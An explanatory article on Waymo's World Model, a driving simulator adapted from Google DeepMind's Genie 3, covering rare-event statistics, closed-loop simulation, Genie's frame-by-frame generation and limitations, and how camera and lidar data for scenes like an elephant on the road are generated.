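# The Waymo World Model: a driving simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3

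## Why robotaxi companies test in simulation, and what Waymo announced

The Waymo World Model is a simulator for self-driving cars in which an AI model generates the scenery, traffic and sensor readings. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, announced it on 6 February 2026. Waymo built it by adapting Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive scenes, to produce the kind of data that a Waymo car's sensors record. Waymo's engineers can use it to test the driving software in situations that none of the company's cars has encountered on the road.

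Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Its cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, though remote staff can step in when a car runs into trouble. Around the time of the announcement, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. By November the company's figure was more than half a million a week, all on surface streets because Waymo had paused its freeway service (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The fleet numbers 4,488 vehicles, judging by two software recalls that appear to cover every car Waymo runs, which Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In a software recall, a company formally notifies NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, of a safety defect and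 fixes it by changing software. Counts of the places Waymo serves vary: Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gave 14 cities in early September, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 operating areas in mid-November.

Waymo calls its automated driving system, including the sensors, computers and software, the Waymo Driver. It relies mainly on three kinds of sensor, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each one does. Cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and each scan produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that traces the shapes around the car. Radar tracks how fast things are moving and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure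 a camera's view. A simulator that produced only video would therefore test only part of the system.

### The arithmetic of rare events

By February 2026 the Waymo Driver had covered nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Those miles included a lot of ordinary driving but surprisingly little of some less common kinds.

If a car meets a certain event once in 100 million miles on average, and such events occur independently and at a steady rate, the number that a fleet meets follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* events is λ^k · e^(−λ) / *k*!, where λ is the expected number. Over 200 million miles, λ is 2, so the chance of no events is e^(−2), or about 13.5%, and the chance of exactly one is about 27%. A fleet with Waymo's mileage therefore has roughly a 40% chance of having at most one example, which is hardly enough to train software, let alone test it. If there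 were a hundred different kinds of event this rare, the fleet would on average never have met 13 or 14 of them. For an event that occurs once in a billion miles, λ is 0.2 and the chance of having no example is 82%.

The same formula can also bound the rate of a failure that has never occurred. If a fleet has driven *N* miles without that failure, the true rate *r* could still be above zero. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no failures would be 5%. Solving e^(−*rN*) = 0.05 gives *rN* = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 million miles without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5 per 100 million miles. Lowering the bound to one per billion miles would require 3 billion miles without a failure. Waymo said in mid-2026 that it was driving more than 4 million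 miles a week, and at 4 million a week, 3 billion miles would take over 14 years.

Waymo's own crash statistics show the effect at a smaller scale. Its safety data page compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, and also uses the Poisson distribution to compute the uncertainty in Waymo's rates. Through December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin without a crash that caused serious injury. Human drivers there have 0.18 such crashes per million miles, so over the same distance they would average about 1.9 and have roughly a one-in-seven chance of having none. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.28 per million miles on Waymo's true rate in Austin, which is above the human rate, so the Austin record alone doesn't show that Waymo is safer. In Los Angeles, Waymo also had no serious-injury crashes, but over 37.9 million miles, a distance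 in which human drivers would average between five and six. The chance of having none at the human rate is well under 1%, so the Los Angeles record is good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The events that a simulator such as the World Model is meant for are much rarer than serious-injury crashes.

Both calculations overstate how much the road data can show. They assume a steady rate, but a flood or a power cut puts dozens of cars in the same situation in one evening and may not happen again for years. A fleet in Phoenix can also add miles indefinitely without collecting any data on snow. The calculations also treat all the miles as if one unchanging driver had driven them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. A strict count for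 the current software would restart with every substantial update.

A larger fleet gives Waymo more data, but it also encounters rare events more often. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000 in October 2026. If each car keeps driving its current weekly distance, the fleet will cover about 20 million miles a week, and an event that occurs once in 100 million miles will happen about every five weeks instead of every 25. Waymo would like its software to have practised for such an event beforehand.

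### Replay, closed loops and world models

The simplest way to test new driving software in simulation is log replay, in which engineers run the software on the sensor record of a real drive. This is cheap and uses real data, but nothing in the recording reacts to the new software. Suppose that in the original drive another car cut across three lanes and the Waymo car braked late. If the new software brakes a second earlier, the car behind still moves exactly as it did in the original drive, and may pass through the spot where the Waymo car now is. The camera images are also wrong, because the cameras recorded them from positions the car no longer occupies. Waymo calls log replay open-loop simulation and likens it to stepping into a video replay.

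In closed-loop simulation, the driving software's actions change what it senses next. Many times a second, the simulator takes the software's steering and braking commands, moves the virtual car, simulates how other road users respond, and sends the software new sensor data. One continuous run is called a rollout. In a conventional simulator, programmers write rules for how traffic behaves and designers build the streets and objects. A world model is an AI model that instead learns from data to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions taken in it. For example, given the last few moments of a scene and the command "brake", it produces the next moment.

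Developers use such simulations both to train driving software and to test it. In training, the software changes in response to the simulated scenes. Waymo uses reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. In testing, the software stays fixed while engineers measure how well it drives. An unrealistic training scene may teach the software a bad habit, though a later test could still catch it. An unrealistic test scene produces a wrong result, which may lead developers to put unsafe software on the road. Careful developers also keep training scenes out of their tests, because software can learn a particular scene without learning the general skill.

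The rate of failures from some kind of event is how often the event occurs per mile multiplied by how likely the software is to mishandle it. A simulated test measures only the second number. Suppose the event occurs once in 100 million miles and the software mishandles it one time in ten. On the road, that makes one failure per billion miles, which Waymo could easily have missed so far. In a simulator, engineers can stage the event a thousand times in a day and should see about a hundred failures. They still have to use road records, weather data and similar sources to learn how often elephants, floods or wrong-way trucks turn up in front of a car. The estimate of the second number is also only as good as the simulation. The difference between how driving software behaves in simulation and on the road is known as the sim-to-real gap, and it may remain even when a generated scene looks convincing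 to a person.

In the last of ten lessons it published in August 2026, Waymo says that nothing can substitute for miles in which the system is solely responsible for the driving, because those miles bring up situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

### Carcraft and SimulationCity

Waymo used simulation for years before it had a world model. Its best-known early simulator was Carcraft, named after the video game *World of Warcraft*. Engineers first built it to replay scenes that Waymo's cars had encountered on public roads, then extended it into a virtual world with models of whole cities. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in 2017 that some 25,000 virtual cars were driving in Carcraft at any time, and that they covered about 2.5 billion miles in 2016, compared with roughly 3 million on real roads. The engineers would take one difficult encounter, such as a car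 cutting in on a roundabout, and vary the speeds and timings to create thousands of versions.

Most of this simulation skipped the sensors. Carcraft usually gave the software a pedestrian's position instead of drawing a pedestrian for it to recognise. This is an efficient way to test decisions, but it cannot reveal a failure to recognise something, such as an elephant.

In 2021 Waymo introduced a second system, SimulationCity. Carcraft had concentrated on single encounters, while SimulationCity was meant to assess entire trips. It was also meant to reproduce conditions that affect the sensors, such as raindrops and low sun. This moved Waymo closer to simulating what the car perceives as well as what it decides.

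### The three pillars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), published two months before the February announcement, explains how simulation fits into the company's work. By "demonstrably safe" Waymo means that it wants to prove safety, not just promise it, and it argues that a capable driving system is not enough to do this. It names three components, which it later called pillars: the Driver, which drives the car; the Simulator, which supplies closed-loop situations for training and testing the Driver; and the Critic, an AI system that evaluates the driving and identifies weak spots.

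All three come from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part of it fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part is a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, and it handles slower reasoning about what a scene means. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane past it may be clear, but the model can still prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo adapts the Foundation Model into a large "teacher" model for each of the three jobs. The teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles at a reasonable cost, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

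The components then work in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning, and the Critic helps score it. In the outer loop, the Critic reviews records of real driverless trips and flags poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the Driver on them. It then tests the revised Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fix worked. Waymo releases the new software to the fleet only after a safety review.

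The Critic, the Simulator and the Driver all derive from the same Foundation Model, so they could share its errors. Waymo has raised a related concern, writing that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". If the Foundation Model misrepresents how deep water looks on a dark road, for example, the Driver might misjudge the water, the Simulator might draw it wrongly and the Critic might miss both errors. This is an inference from the design, and Waymo has published nothing that shows how often it happens. Besides the Critic, a separate layer of software on the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, human experts review the evidence before a release, and driving on real roads continues to provide corrections, though only after a car has met the problem.

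### The announcement of 6 February 2026

Waymo introduced the World Model as the part of the simulation pillar that generates the environments. It is built on Genie 3, which was first trained on a very large and varied collection of videos (pre-training). Waymo then trained it further for driving (post-training), so that it produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene through the car's driving actions, the layout of the road and other road users, or written prompts. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there. A more efficient variant handles longer rollouts. Waymo illustrated these capabilities with short clips, including a tornado, an elephant and a recorded drive changed to follow a new route.

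Waymo had already shown some of this in December, in a street scene with wholly synthetic camera and lidar data, where text prompts set the weather and the time of day. The model announced in February was new in that it built on training with a vast amount of general video. According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry are trained from scratch, and only on driving data that their makers have collected, so they have little information about things their makers' cars have not encountered. General video presumably includes plenty of elephants. If what the model learned from it carries over properly into driving scenes, it eases the first of the two problems in the arithmetic above, the lack of any examples.

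In the announcement, Waymo cited nearly 200 million real miles and "billions of miles in virtual worlds". The virtual figure describes the Waymo Driver's simulated driving in general, and Waymo did not say how much of it, if any, took place in the World Model. Waymo had been running simulators since the days of Carcraft, so the total would have reached billions without the World Model. By August, Waymo was citing "tens of billions" of simulated miles, but it did so in a sentence about the road miles its cars cover each week, so it is unclear whether the larger number is weekly too.

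Waymo left out most of the technical details an outside engineer would want. It named Genie 3 as the base but did not otherwise describe the model's architecture, or explain how the lidar points and camera images of a scene stay consistent with each other. It did not say which videos went into the pre-training or how much of its own driving data went into the post-training. It published no benchmark results and no independent evaluation, as The Decoder also points out in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. It did not mention radar, the third of the Waymo Driver's main sensors. Waymo also did not explain how the World Model relates to the Waymo Foundation Model, which it had described in December as a world model and as the basis of its Simulator.

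Waymo also did not make clear whether it uses the new model for training, testing or both. It wrote of preparing the Driver for rare situations and of a more rigorous safety benchmark, but gave no example of a generated scene leading to a change in the driving software.

A reporter asked Waymo about two situations that had caused it problems. At the time, NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, were looking into incidents in which Waymo cars had failed to stop for school buses in Austin, and Waymo had filed a software recall over them. In December, a mass power outage had disrupted its service in San Francisco. According to TTNews' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), a Waymo spokeswoman declined to comment on whether the company had simulated either situation, but said that the World Model "can simulate virtually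 any scene". Stopped school buses are common, and a simulator did not need Genie 3 to stage one. But a simulation can reveal the Driver's mistake only if someone thinks to run the scene and the simulated bus is enough like a real one.

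## Genie 3, the video world model underneath

Genie 3 turns a written description of a place into video that a person can steer through with a keyboard. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), who lead the Genie team at Google DeepMind, announced it on 5 August 2025 in *Genie 3*. They reported that it generates 720p images at 24 frames a second, allows a few minutes of continuous interaction, and has a visual memory that reaches back about one minute. Video game programmers write an engine that determines how balls bounce and how light reflects. Genie 3 learned such things from data, and Fruchter explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that it works "with no game engine running in the background".

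### One frame at a time

A session begins with a prompt, which is either text alone or text with an image. From then on the model repeats one cycle:

1. The user presses a key, for example to move forward or turn left.
2. The model computes the next frame from the prompt, the frames it has already generated and the key press.
3. The new frame appears on the screen and joins the frames from which the model will compute the next one.

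At 24 frames a second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. The user's key press also has to travel over the internet to a cluster of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the picture has to travel back.

Parker-Holder describes Genie as "more of a language model than a classic video model" in *Like 2021 with LLMs*, a May 2026 interview in heise online. Genie generates video frame by frame, basing each frame on what came before, as a language model does with text. A classic video generator produces a whole clip at once, so it can't respond to the driving software's actions partway through, as closed-loop simulation requires. If the software brakes after frame 100, frame 101 must show the car starting to slow.

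At Genie 3's 24 frames per second, a car travelling at 65 mph, or about 29 metres a second, moves 1.2 metres between frames. At 25 mph it moves a little under half a metre. One minute of memory is 1,440 frames, or about 1.7 kilometres of road at 65 mph. A 720p image is normally 1,280 pixels wide. If it covers a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 100 metres away will be about 19 pixels high, and a car doing 65 mph would reach that pedestrian in three and a half seconds. Letters 15 centimetres tall on a street sign 50 metres away would be about 3 pixels high, too small to read. These figures apply to Genie 3. Waymo did not give a resolution, frame rate or memory length for the World Model.

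Waymo may not need Genie 3's speed. A person notices any delay, but a simulator running driving software can pause its clock until the next frame is ready. Slow generation mainly costs money, because a million simulated miles at 25 mph is 40,000 hours of driving to generate. Waymo describes one efficient version of the World Model as real-time, and used it for a clip that begins as a recorded encounter with a wrong-way vehicle and continues with generated camera and lidar images.

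### Learning actions from unlabelled video

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) described a way for a model to learn what a key press does from videos that have no record of the keys the player pressed. Hardly any video on the internet has such a record. The researchers used this method to build the first model in the series. They gathered 30,000 hours of internet videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across the screen, and trained a system with about 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on the pictures alone.

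The system has three parts. A video tokenizer compresses each frame into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 codes. A latent action model infers the action between one frame and the next. A dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens from the action and the tokens of the earlier frames.

The latent action model consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and describes the change between them by picking one of eight codes. The decoder receives the frames so far and the code, and has to reconstruct the next frame. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The code is the decoder's only information about what happened next, and it carries just three bits, so training favours codes for the most important changes that the earlier frames don't already reveal. A character in mid-fall will keep falling, so a code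 for that would be wasted. Whether a character standing on a ledge will jump or turn left is much harder to predict, so the codes come to represent choices like these.

After training, Bruce and colleagues discarded all of the latent action model except the eight codes. A player supplies a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7, and the dynamics model generates the next frame. The player doesn't know at first what each number does, but the numbers kept their meanings from scene to scene. The researchers compare working them out to learning the buttons on a new controller.

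They also tested whether the codes correspond to real actions. They ran the latent action model on recordings of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game that the system had almost certainly never encountered, and trained a game-playing program to predict the codes for the expert's actions. With as few as 200 labelled examples for translating codes into real key presses, the program scored as well as one trained on the expert's real key presses. In another experiment, they trained a smaller version on videos of robot arms, without the commands that had moved the arms, and it learned consistent codes for movements such as down, up and left.

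Dashcam footage has the same problem, since there is plenty of it online but almost none includes a record of the steering and pedals. The method would probably not transfer perfectly, because the player causes much of the unpredictable change on screen in a platform game, while other vehicles also move unpredictably on a road. A code might end up representing a truck's lane change instead of the driver's own steering. Eight codes also can't express how hard a driver brakes. Waymo has an easier option for its post-training, because its cars presumably record their steering and braking along with the sensor data. It has not said how it taught the World Model to respond to driving actions.

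DeepMind has published no comparable paper for Genie 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter ask researchers to cite their announcement, but in it they do not describe the architecture, the training data or how the model learned actions. It is therefore unclear whether Genie 3 still uses latent actions.

The first Genie ran at about one frame a second, had a memory of 16 frames, and learned from video of 160 by 90 pixels. Genie 2, released in December 2024, turned a single image into a 3D world that a user could explore with keyboard and mouse (Google DeepMind, 2024). Genie 3's memory covers 90 times as many frames as the first Genie's, and each of its frames has 64 times as many pixels as a frame of the first Genie's training video.

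### How errors accumulate

Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that generating a world frame by frame is generally harder than generating a whole video, because inaccuracies tend to accumulate. DeepLearning.AI's *Game Worlds on Tap* explains that after the starting image, Genie 2 works from compressed frames it generated itself. The 500th frame therefore depends on hundreds of generated frames, any of which may contain small mistakes, and the model receives no new real picture to correct them.

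Suppose each frame shifts a lane line by one millimetre from its position in the previous frame. If the shifts go left or right at random, they mostly cancel out. The typical error grows with the square root of the number of frames, and after 1,440 frames (one minute at 24 frames per second) it is about 4 centimetres. If the shifts always go left, the line ends up 1.44 metres out of place, about 40% of the width of a freeway lane. Errors can also compound. If each frame enlarges the existing error by 0.5%, the error after one minute is about 1,300 times its original size.

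Errors can compound because a model trained on real video may have had no training on the slight blurs and distortions in the frames it generates. As its input becomes less like its training video, its next prediction is likely to get worse. Developers can reduce the problem by including a model's own imperfect output in its training, but DeepMind has not said how it limits the problem in Genie 3.

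Slow drift would be hard to notice in a driving test because each frame might look fine on its own. If a lane gradually narrowed over a minute, the driving software might slow down or move over, and engineers could mistake a fault in the simulator for a fault in the driving.

### Memory without a 3D model

A generator with too little memory can lose track of the player's location. *Genie 2* (Willison, 2024) describes Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that generated each frame from the previous one. Whenever the player looked straight up at the sky, Oasis produced a new world, because a frame of plain sky contains almost no information about the ground below.

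Genie 3 can use up to a minute of earlier frames to generate new ones. In one of DeepMind's examples, the trees beside a building go out of view and look the same when they return. Other methods achieve this with an explicit 3D representation. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, uses a neural network to store the colour and density of every point in a scene, while Gaussian splatting stores the scene as many small translucent blobs. When the viewer looks away and back, the computer draws the same stored scene again. Genie 3 doesn't depend on such a representation. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its consistency an emergent capability, which normally means that it arose from training and engineers didn't build it in. They also say that its worlds are far more dynamic because the model creates them frame by frame. A scene can flood or catch fire without anyone rebuilding a 3D model.

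Starling Lab (2026), based at Stanford, used Genie 3 to generate a scene of the Dust Bowl and found that it felt spatially coherent "for the first thirty seconds or so". That is shorter than DeepMind's figures suggest, though it is only one impression of a single scene.

Driving demands less of this memory than wandering around a building does, because a car seldom returns to the same place within a minute. Keeping track of objects that are briefly hidden matters more on the road. A cyclist who passes behind a parked truck for three seconds, or 72 frames, should come out on the other side on the same bicycle and at a plausible speed. Three seconds is well within Genie 3's memory, but nothing guarantees that the cyclist will reappear correctly. Engineers also have no stored list of objects to check the video against, unless they specify the positions of road users themselves, as Waymo's scene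 layout control allows.

### What Genie 3's limitations would mean on a road

Genie 3's most important limitation for driving is its handling of several independent agents. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe accurate modelling of interactions between agents as an open research problem. At a four-way stop, each driver watches the others, and the order in which they go can depend on who hesitates. If generated drivers always gave way, software that pushed in would seem to be driving well. Waymo's scene layout control appears to avoid part of the problem, because engineers can specify how the other road users behave and the model only has to draw them. But something still has to determine how those road users respond when the Waymo car does something unexpected. If engineers fix their paths in advance, they can't react to the car, which is also the weakness of log replay. A separate traffic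 model could control them, but Waymo has not said whether it uses one for this.

Genie 3 also can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy. Waymo's cars use detailed maps of the areas they serve, so if the model generated a real San Francisco junction with an extra lane, the camera images would contradict the map. Waymo's adaptation appears to reduce this problem, because engineers can start from a recorded drive or a dashcam video and control the road layout. DeepMind also tried to address it in May 2026. *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) introduced worlds that start from Google's street photographs of a real place, with the model generating the world from there. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* noted soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions in the early examples.

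Genie 3 often produces clear text only if the user includes the wording in the prompt. A stop sign would still be recognisable from its shape and colour, but a speed limit, a "no turn on red" notice or a detour sign needs legible characters. If driving software ignored a garbled sign, engineers would learn little about how it responds to a real one. They could put the wording of each sign in the prompt, but a city street may have dozens of them. Waymo says its engineers can set the state of traffic lights, but it has not said whether the World Model can produce readable signs.

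Users can directly perform only a narrow range of actions in Genie 3. This is less of a problem for a car than for a robot with hands, since driving is mostly steering, accelerating and braking. But the strength of each action matters. From 65 mph, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 53 metres, while one that brakes half as hard needs about 106. A simulator with only one "brake" command could not distinguish between them. Waymo says the World Model follows specific driving inputs, which suggests it addresses this limitation, but Waymo has published no measurements of how closely the generated motion matches those inputs.

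Genie 3 users can also type instructions to change a scene while it is running, for example to alter the weather or add a character. DeepMind calls these changes promptable world events. With a feature like this, an engineer could let the driving software drive normally, type that a dog runs into the road, and then repeat the run without the dog. The comparison would be fair only if the rest of the scene were the same both times, which a generative model doesn't guarantee. Waymo's language control resembles this feature, but Waymo did not say whether engineers can use it partway through a run.

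A few minutes of interaction is enough to simulate a merge or a difficult junction, but not most taxi rides. Waymo's more efficient variant can run for longer, though Waymo did not say how many minutes.

### Project Genie and Genie 4

DeepMind first gave access to Genie 3 only to a small group of academics and creators. On 29 January 2026, eight days before Waymo's announcement, Google opened a web version to adult subscribers to Google AI Ultra in the United States, as Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) announced in *Project Genie*. This version limited each world to 60 seconds and had no promptable events. Google warned that the worlds might not follow real-world physics and that characters could be slow to respond to the controls. A delay of a fifth of a second is a nuisance in a game, but a simulated car at 65 mph would travel nearly 6 metres in that time before it began to brake. By November,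 Google had raised the limit for Genie 3 worlds to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced Genie 3's successor on 27 October 2026. The new model generates sound along with the pictures, and DeepMind says it also simulates physics and human movement more realistically. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Hadsell, Rivas and Qi as calling the simulation of people "the most dramatic leap". That improvement could be valuable for driving, since heise online still listed moving people in May among the things Genie could not simulate. Sound could help too, because Waymo's cars have microphones that pick up sirens.

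Genie 4 also relies on other Google models. Gemini Omni, a video generator, helps keep the scene realistic. A Gemini reasoning model breaks the user's request into steps, checks the frames to see whether each step succeeded, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. In a driving simulator, a planner like this could create an incident that unfolds in steps, such as a truck that sheds its load and then stops in the lane.

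According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, visual details in the model's worlds can change over time and objects may not persist as they should. This drift becomes more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex edits, or when the user moves through the scene, as a simulated car does nearly all the time. DeepMind still lists interacting agents, real places, legible text and short duration as limitations, but no longer lists the narrow range of actions.

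It is unclear whether Genie 4 can run for longer than Genie 3. Google DeepMind gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction for Genie 4, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3. However, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. The figures may measure different things. Google opened Genie 4 to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and released a version for developers the next day, with the resolution still at 720p (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

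Waymo does not appear to have said whether it uses Genie 4. DeepMind does not mention Waymo on its Genie 4 page, where its example of training machines is from robotics. In May, when Genie 3 was the latest version, Rivas, Herbert and Segaran wrote that Genie was helping Waymo simulate roads. To switch to Genie 4, Waymo would presumably have to repeat its post-training and recheck how well the results match real driving.

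## The elephant scene: generating an unrecorded event in camera and lidar

One clip in the World Model announcement shows a Waymo car meeting an elephant on the road. Waymo also published a lidar version of an elephant encounter, as a moving point cloud that readers could rotate.

The other animals in the announcement were a lion and a Texas longhorn. It also showed a pedestrian in a T. rex costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Waymo generated scenes of extreme weather and disasters as well: a tornado, a drive out of a raging fire, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a snow-covered street of palm trees in a tropical city. Four more clips show dangerous driving or obstacles: a reckless driver going off the road, a vehicle ahead driving into tree branches, another with furniture balanced precariously on top, and a broken-down truck facing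 the wrong way and blocking the road.

The elephant scene is one of the easier ones in this collection to generate in lidar because an elephant is a large, solid object. Smoke, water and falling snow scatter or deflect laser light in ways that are much harder to infer from video.

### From a prompt to a scene

Engineers create scenes like this with language control, which Waymo describes as the most flexible of the model's three controls. They can write a description to generate an entirely synthetic scene, as Waymo did for the elephant, or to change an existing one. Waymo's examples include six times of day, from dawn to night, and five weather conditions: cloudy, foggy, rainy, snowy and sunny. If engineers can combine these freely, they can make 30 versions of one scene. Waymo has not published its prompts, but one for the elephant might read "an elephant stands in the right-hand lane of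 a suburban street at noon".

A prompt like that leaves the elephant's exact distance, size and heading open. Adding "30 metres ahead" might not help much, since descriptions of videos seldom include measured distances. To find out how late the Waymo Driver can notice an elephant and still stop, engineers would have to place the animal precisely. Scene layout control lets them do this for other road users, but Waymo has not said whether it works for animals. The labels in the public dataset that Waymo released for researchers, including 12.6 million 3D boxes in the lidar recordings, cover only vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

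Lidar supplies its own light, so a prompt that changes noon to night should darken the camera images and leave the lidar data almost unchanged. Fog and falling snow should alter both, because droplets and flakes reflect some of the laser light before it reaches the objects behind them. Engineers can check for these effects even in a scene that nobody has recorded. If the generated lidar data changed much at sunset or stayed the same in thick fog, something would be wrong with the model.

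### What lidar records of an elephant

A lidar pulse travels to the object and back, so the range is *r* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay. For an elephant 30 metres away, the round trip is 60 metres and takes about 200 nanoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond would change the measured range by about 15 centimetres.

The sensor repeats this in thousands of directions, and the results fit into a grid called a range image. Each row corresponds to a vertical angle, each column to a horizontal angle, and each cell holds a distance where a photograph would have a colour. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Waymo model for converting dashcam video, adds three more values to each cell: the strength of the reflection, how stretched the returning pulse is, and whether any reflection came back.

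Software turns each cell into a point in space from its range *r*, horizontal angle *θ* and vertical angle *φ*:

- *x* = *r* · cos *φ* · cos *θ* (distance ahead)
- *y* = *r* · cos *φ* · sin *θ* (distance to the left)
- *z* = *r* · sin *φ* (height relative to the sensor)

Suppose a pulse goes out 10 degrees to the left and 2 degrees below the horizontal, and returns from 30 metres away. The point it hit is 29.5 metres ahead, 5.2 metres to the left and 1 metre below the sensor. If the sensor sits 2 metres above the road, the point is about a metre off the ground and could be on the elephant's leg. The software also has to correct for the car's motion, because at 25 mph the car moves 1.1 metres during a tenth-of-a-second scan.

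An elephant 3 metres tall spans about 5.7 degrees vertically at a distance of 30 metres. If the lidar's rows are 0.2 degrees apart (an illustrative figure, not a Waymo specification), about 28 of them hit the animal. About 14 hit it at 60 metres, and eight or nine at 100 metres. If the columns are also 0.2 degrees apart, a 5-metre-long elephant standing side-on at 30 metres covers about 47 of them. A trunk 20 centimetres thick covers only two, and most pulses miss the tail.

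*UniDriveDreamer* (2026) describes a model that generates video and lidar together. The paper explains that researchers usually work with range images because their format is similar to that of ordinary pictures, which allows the use of established methods for generating images and video.

### Carrying knowledge from video into lidar

Waymo writes that its post-training transfers Genie 3's knowledge of the world "from 2D video into 3D lidar outputs unique to Waymo's hardware suite". The company doesn't elaborate. Presumably, Genie 3's training videos could teach it what elephants look like and how they walk, but not what a Waymo lidar records when it scans one.

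Waymo's cars record video and lidar at the same time, so each drive shows how a visible scene appears in lidar. A model can learn general relationships from enough of these paired recordings. For instance, a surface that curves away in the image also curves away in the point cloud, and an object that hides another must be closer. The model may learn these relationships from trucks, hedges and pedestrians, but if they are general enough, they should also hold for an elephant. Its knowledge of elephants then comes from pre-training and its knowledge of lidar from post-training, even though no training example pairs an elephant with lidar.

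There are at least two ways to build such a system. A model can generate the camera images first and then derive the lidar data from them, or generate both together so that each influences the other. Waymo has not said which approach the World Model uses. *LiFi* (2026) notes that research on generating lidar directly from camera images is still relatively limited.

### A published comparison: HelloWorld

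*HelloWorld* (September 2026) describes a driving world model that generates seven-camera video and then matching lidar data. The paper reports much of what Waymo left out, including training data, architecture and measured errors. The system shows one way to get from general video to lidar, but Waymo's model may work quite differently.

The HelloWorld team built a 2-billion-parameter system from Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video model. They first trained it on 3.66 million clips of just under three seconds each. About 35% came from a fleet of cars and the rest from general collections, such as videos of people walking through cities, indoor scenes and video games. The model then learned to generate the seven camera views together, and finally to follow road maps and 3D boxes marking objects' positions. The team removed many recordings of uneventful driving but kept every usable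 one with a rare tag, including those with animals.

The model also takes a text description. During training on all seven cameras, only the wide front camera received the full caption, while each of the others received a short introduction specific to its view. The team did this to keep the model from applying one description to every direction. Otherwise, "an elephant stands ahead" might put an elephant in all seven views.

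The model turns random noise into video in steps. In training, the team mixes a compressed real clip *x*₀ with noise *ε* to get *x*_σ = (1 − *σ*)*x*₀ + *σε*, where *σ* sets the share of noise. The network learns to predict *ε* − *x*₀, the direction from the clean clip towards the noise. To generate a new clip, the model starts with pure noise (*σ* = 1) and moves in the opposite direction until *σ* reaches zero. The original version takes 20 steps, and a faster version, trained to imitate it, takes four. The faster version still takes 143 seconds on eight GPUs to produce 6.1 seconds of video for the seven cameras, though nearly half of that time is spent writing the video files.

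An elephant that walks from one camera's view into the next should look like the same animal in the same place. The team tested consistency between cameras by matching points in overlapping views and measuring how far they were from positions that fit the cameras' geometry. The average error was 1.7 pixels in real video, 3.5 pixels in video that the fast version generated from a real first frame, and 4.2 pixels when it had no real first frame, as in a scene generated entirely from a prompt.

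#### Adding the lidar

The lidar part of the system begins with a compressor trained on 50,000 short lidar recordings. Its range images have 1,792 columns, or one every 0.2 degrees. They record range and whether a pulse returned, but not the strength of the reflection, which a separate part of the system predicts.

A slightly blurred outline is harmless in a photograph, but in a range image it can put points in empty air. If an elephant stands 30 metres away and the building behind it is 60 metres away, averaging the two distances at the elephant's edge puts a point at 45 metres, where there is nothing. The team therefore added a penalty for points in such gaps, which they call "no man's land", and another for blurred or misplaced edges.

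To generate a lidar scan, the system starts with noise and keeps the camera video fixed. At each step, the network compares the scan with all seven camera views across time. Its inputs also include the direction of each part of the scan and whether a camera covers that part. To train the network to produce accurate distances, the team converted its output back into range images and compared them with real scans.
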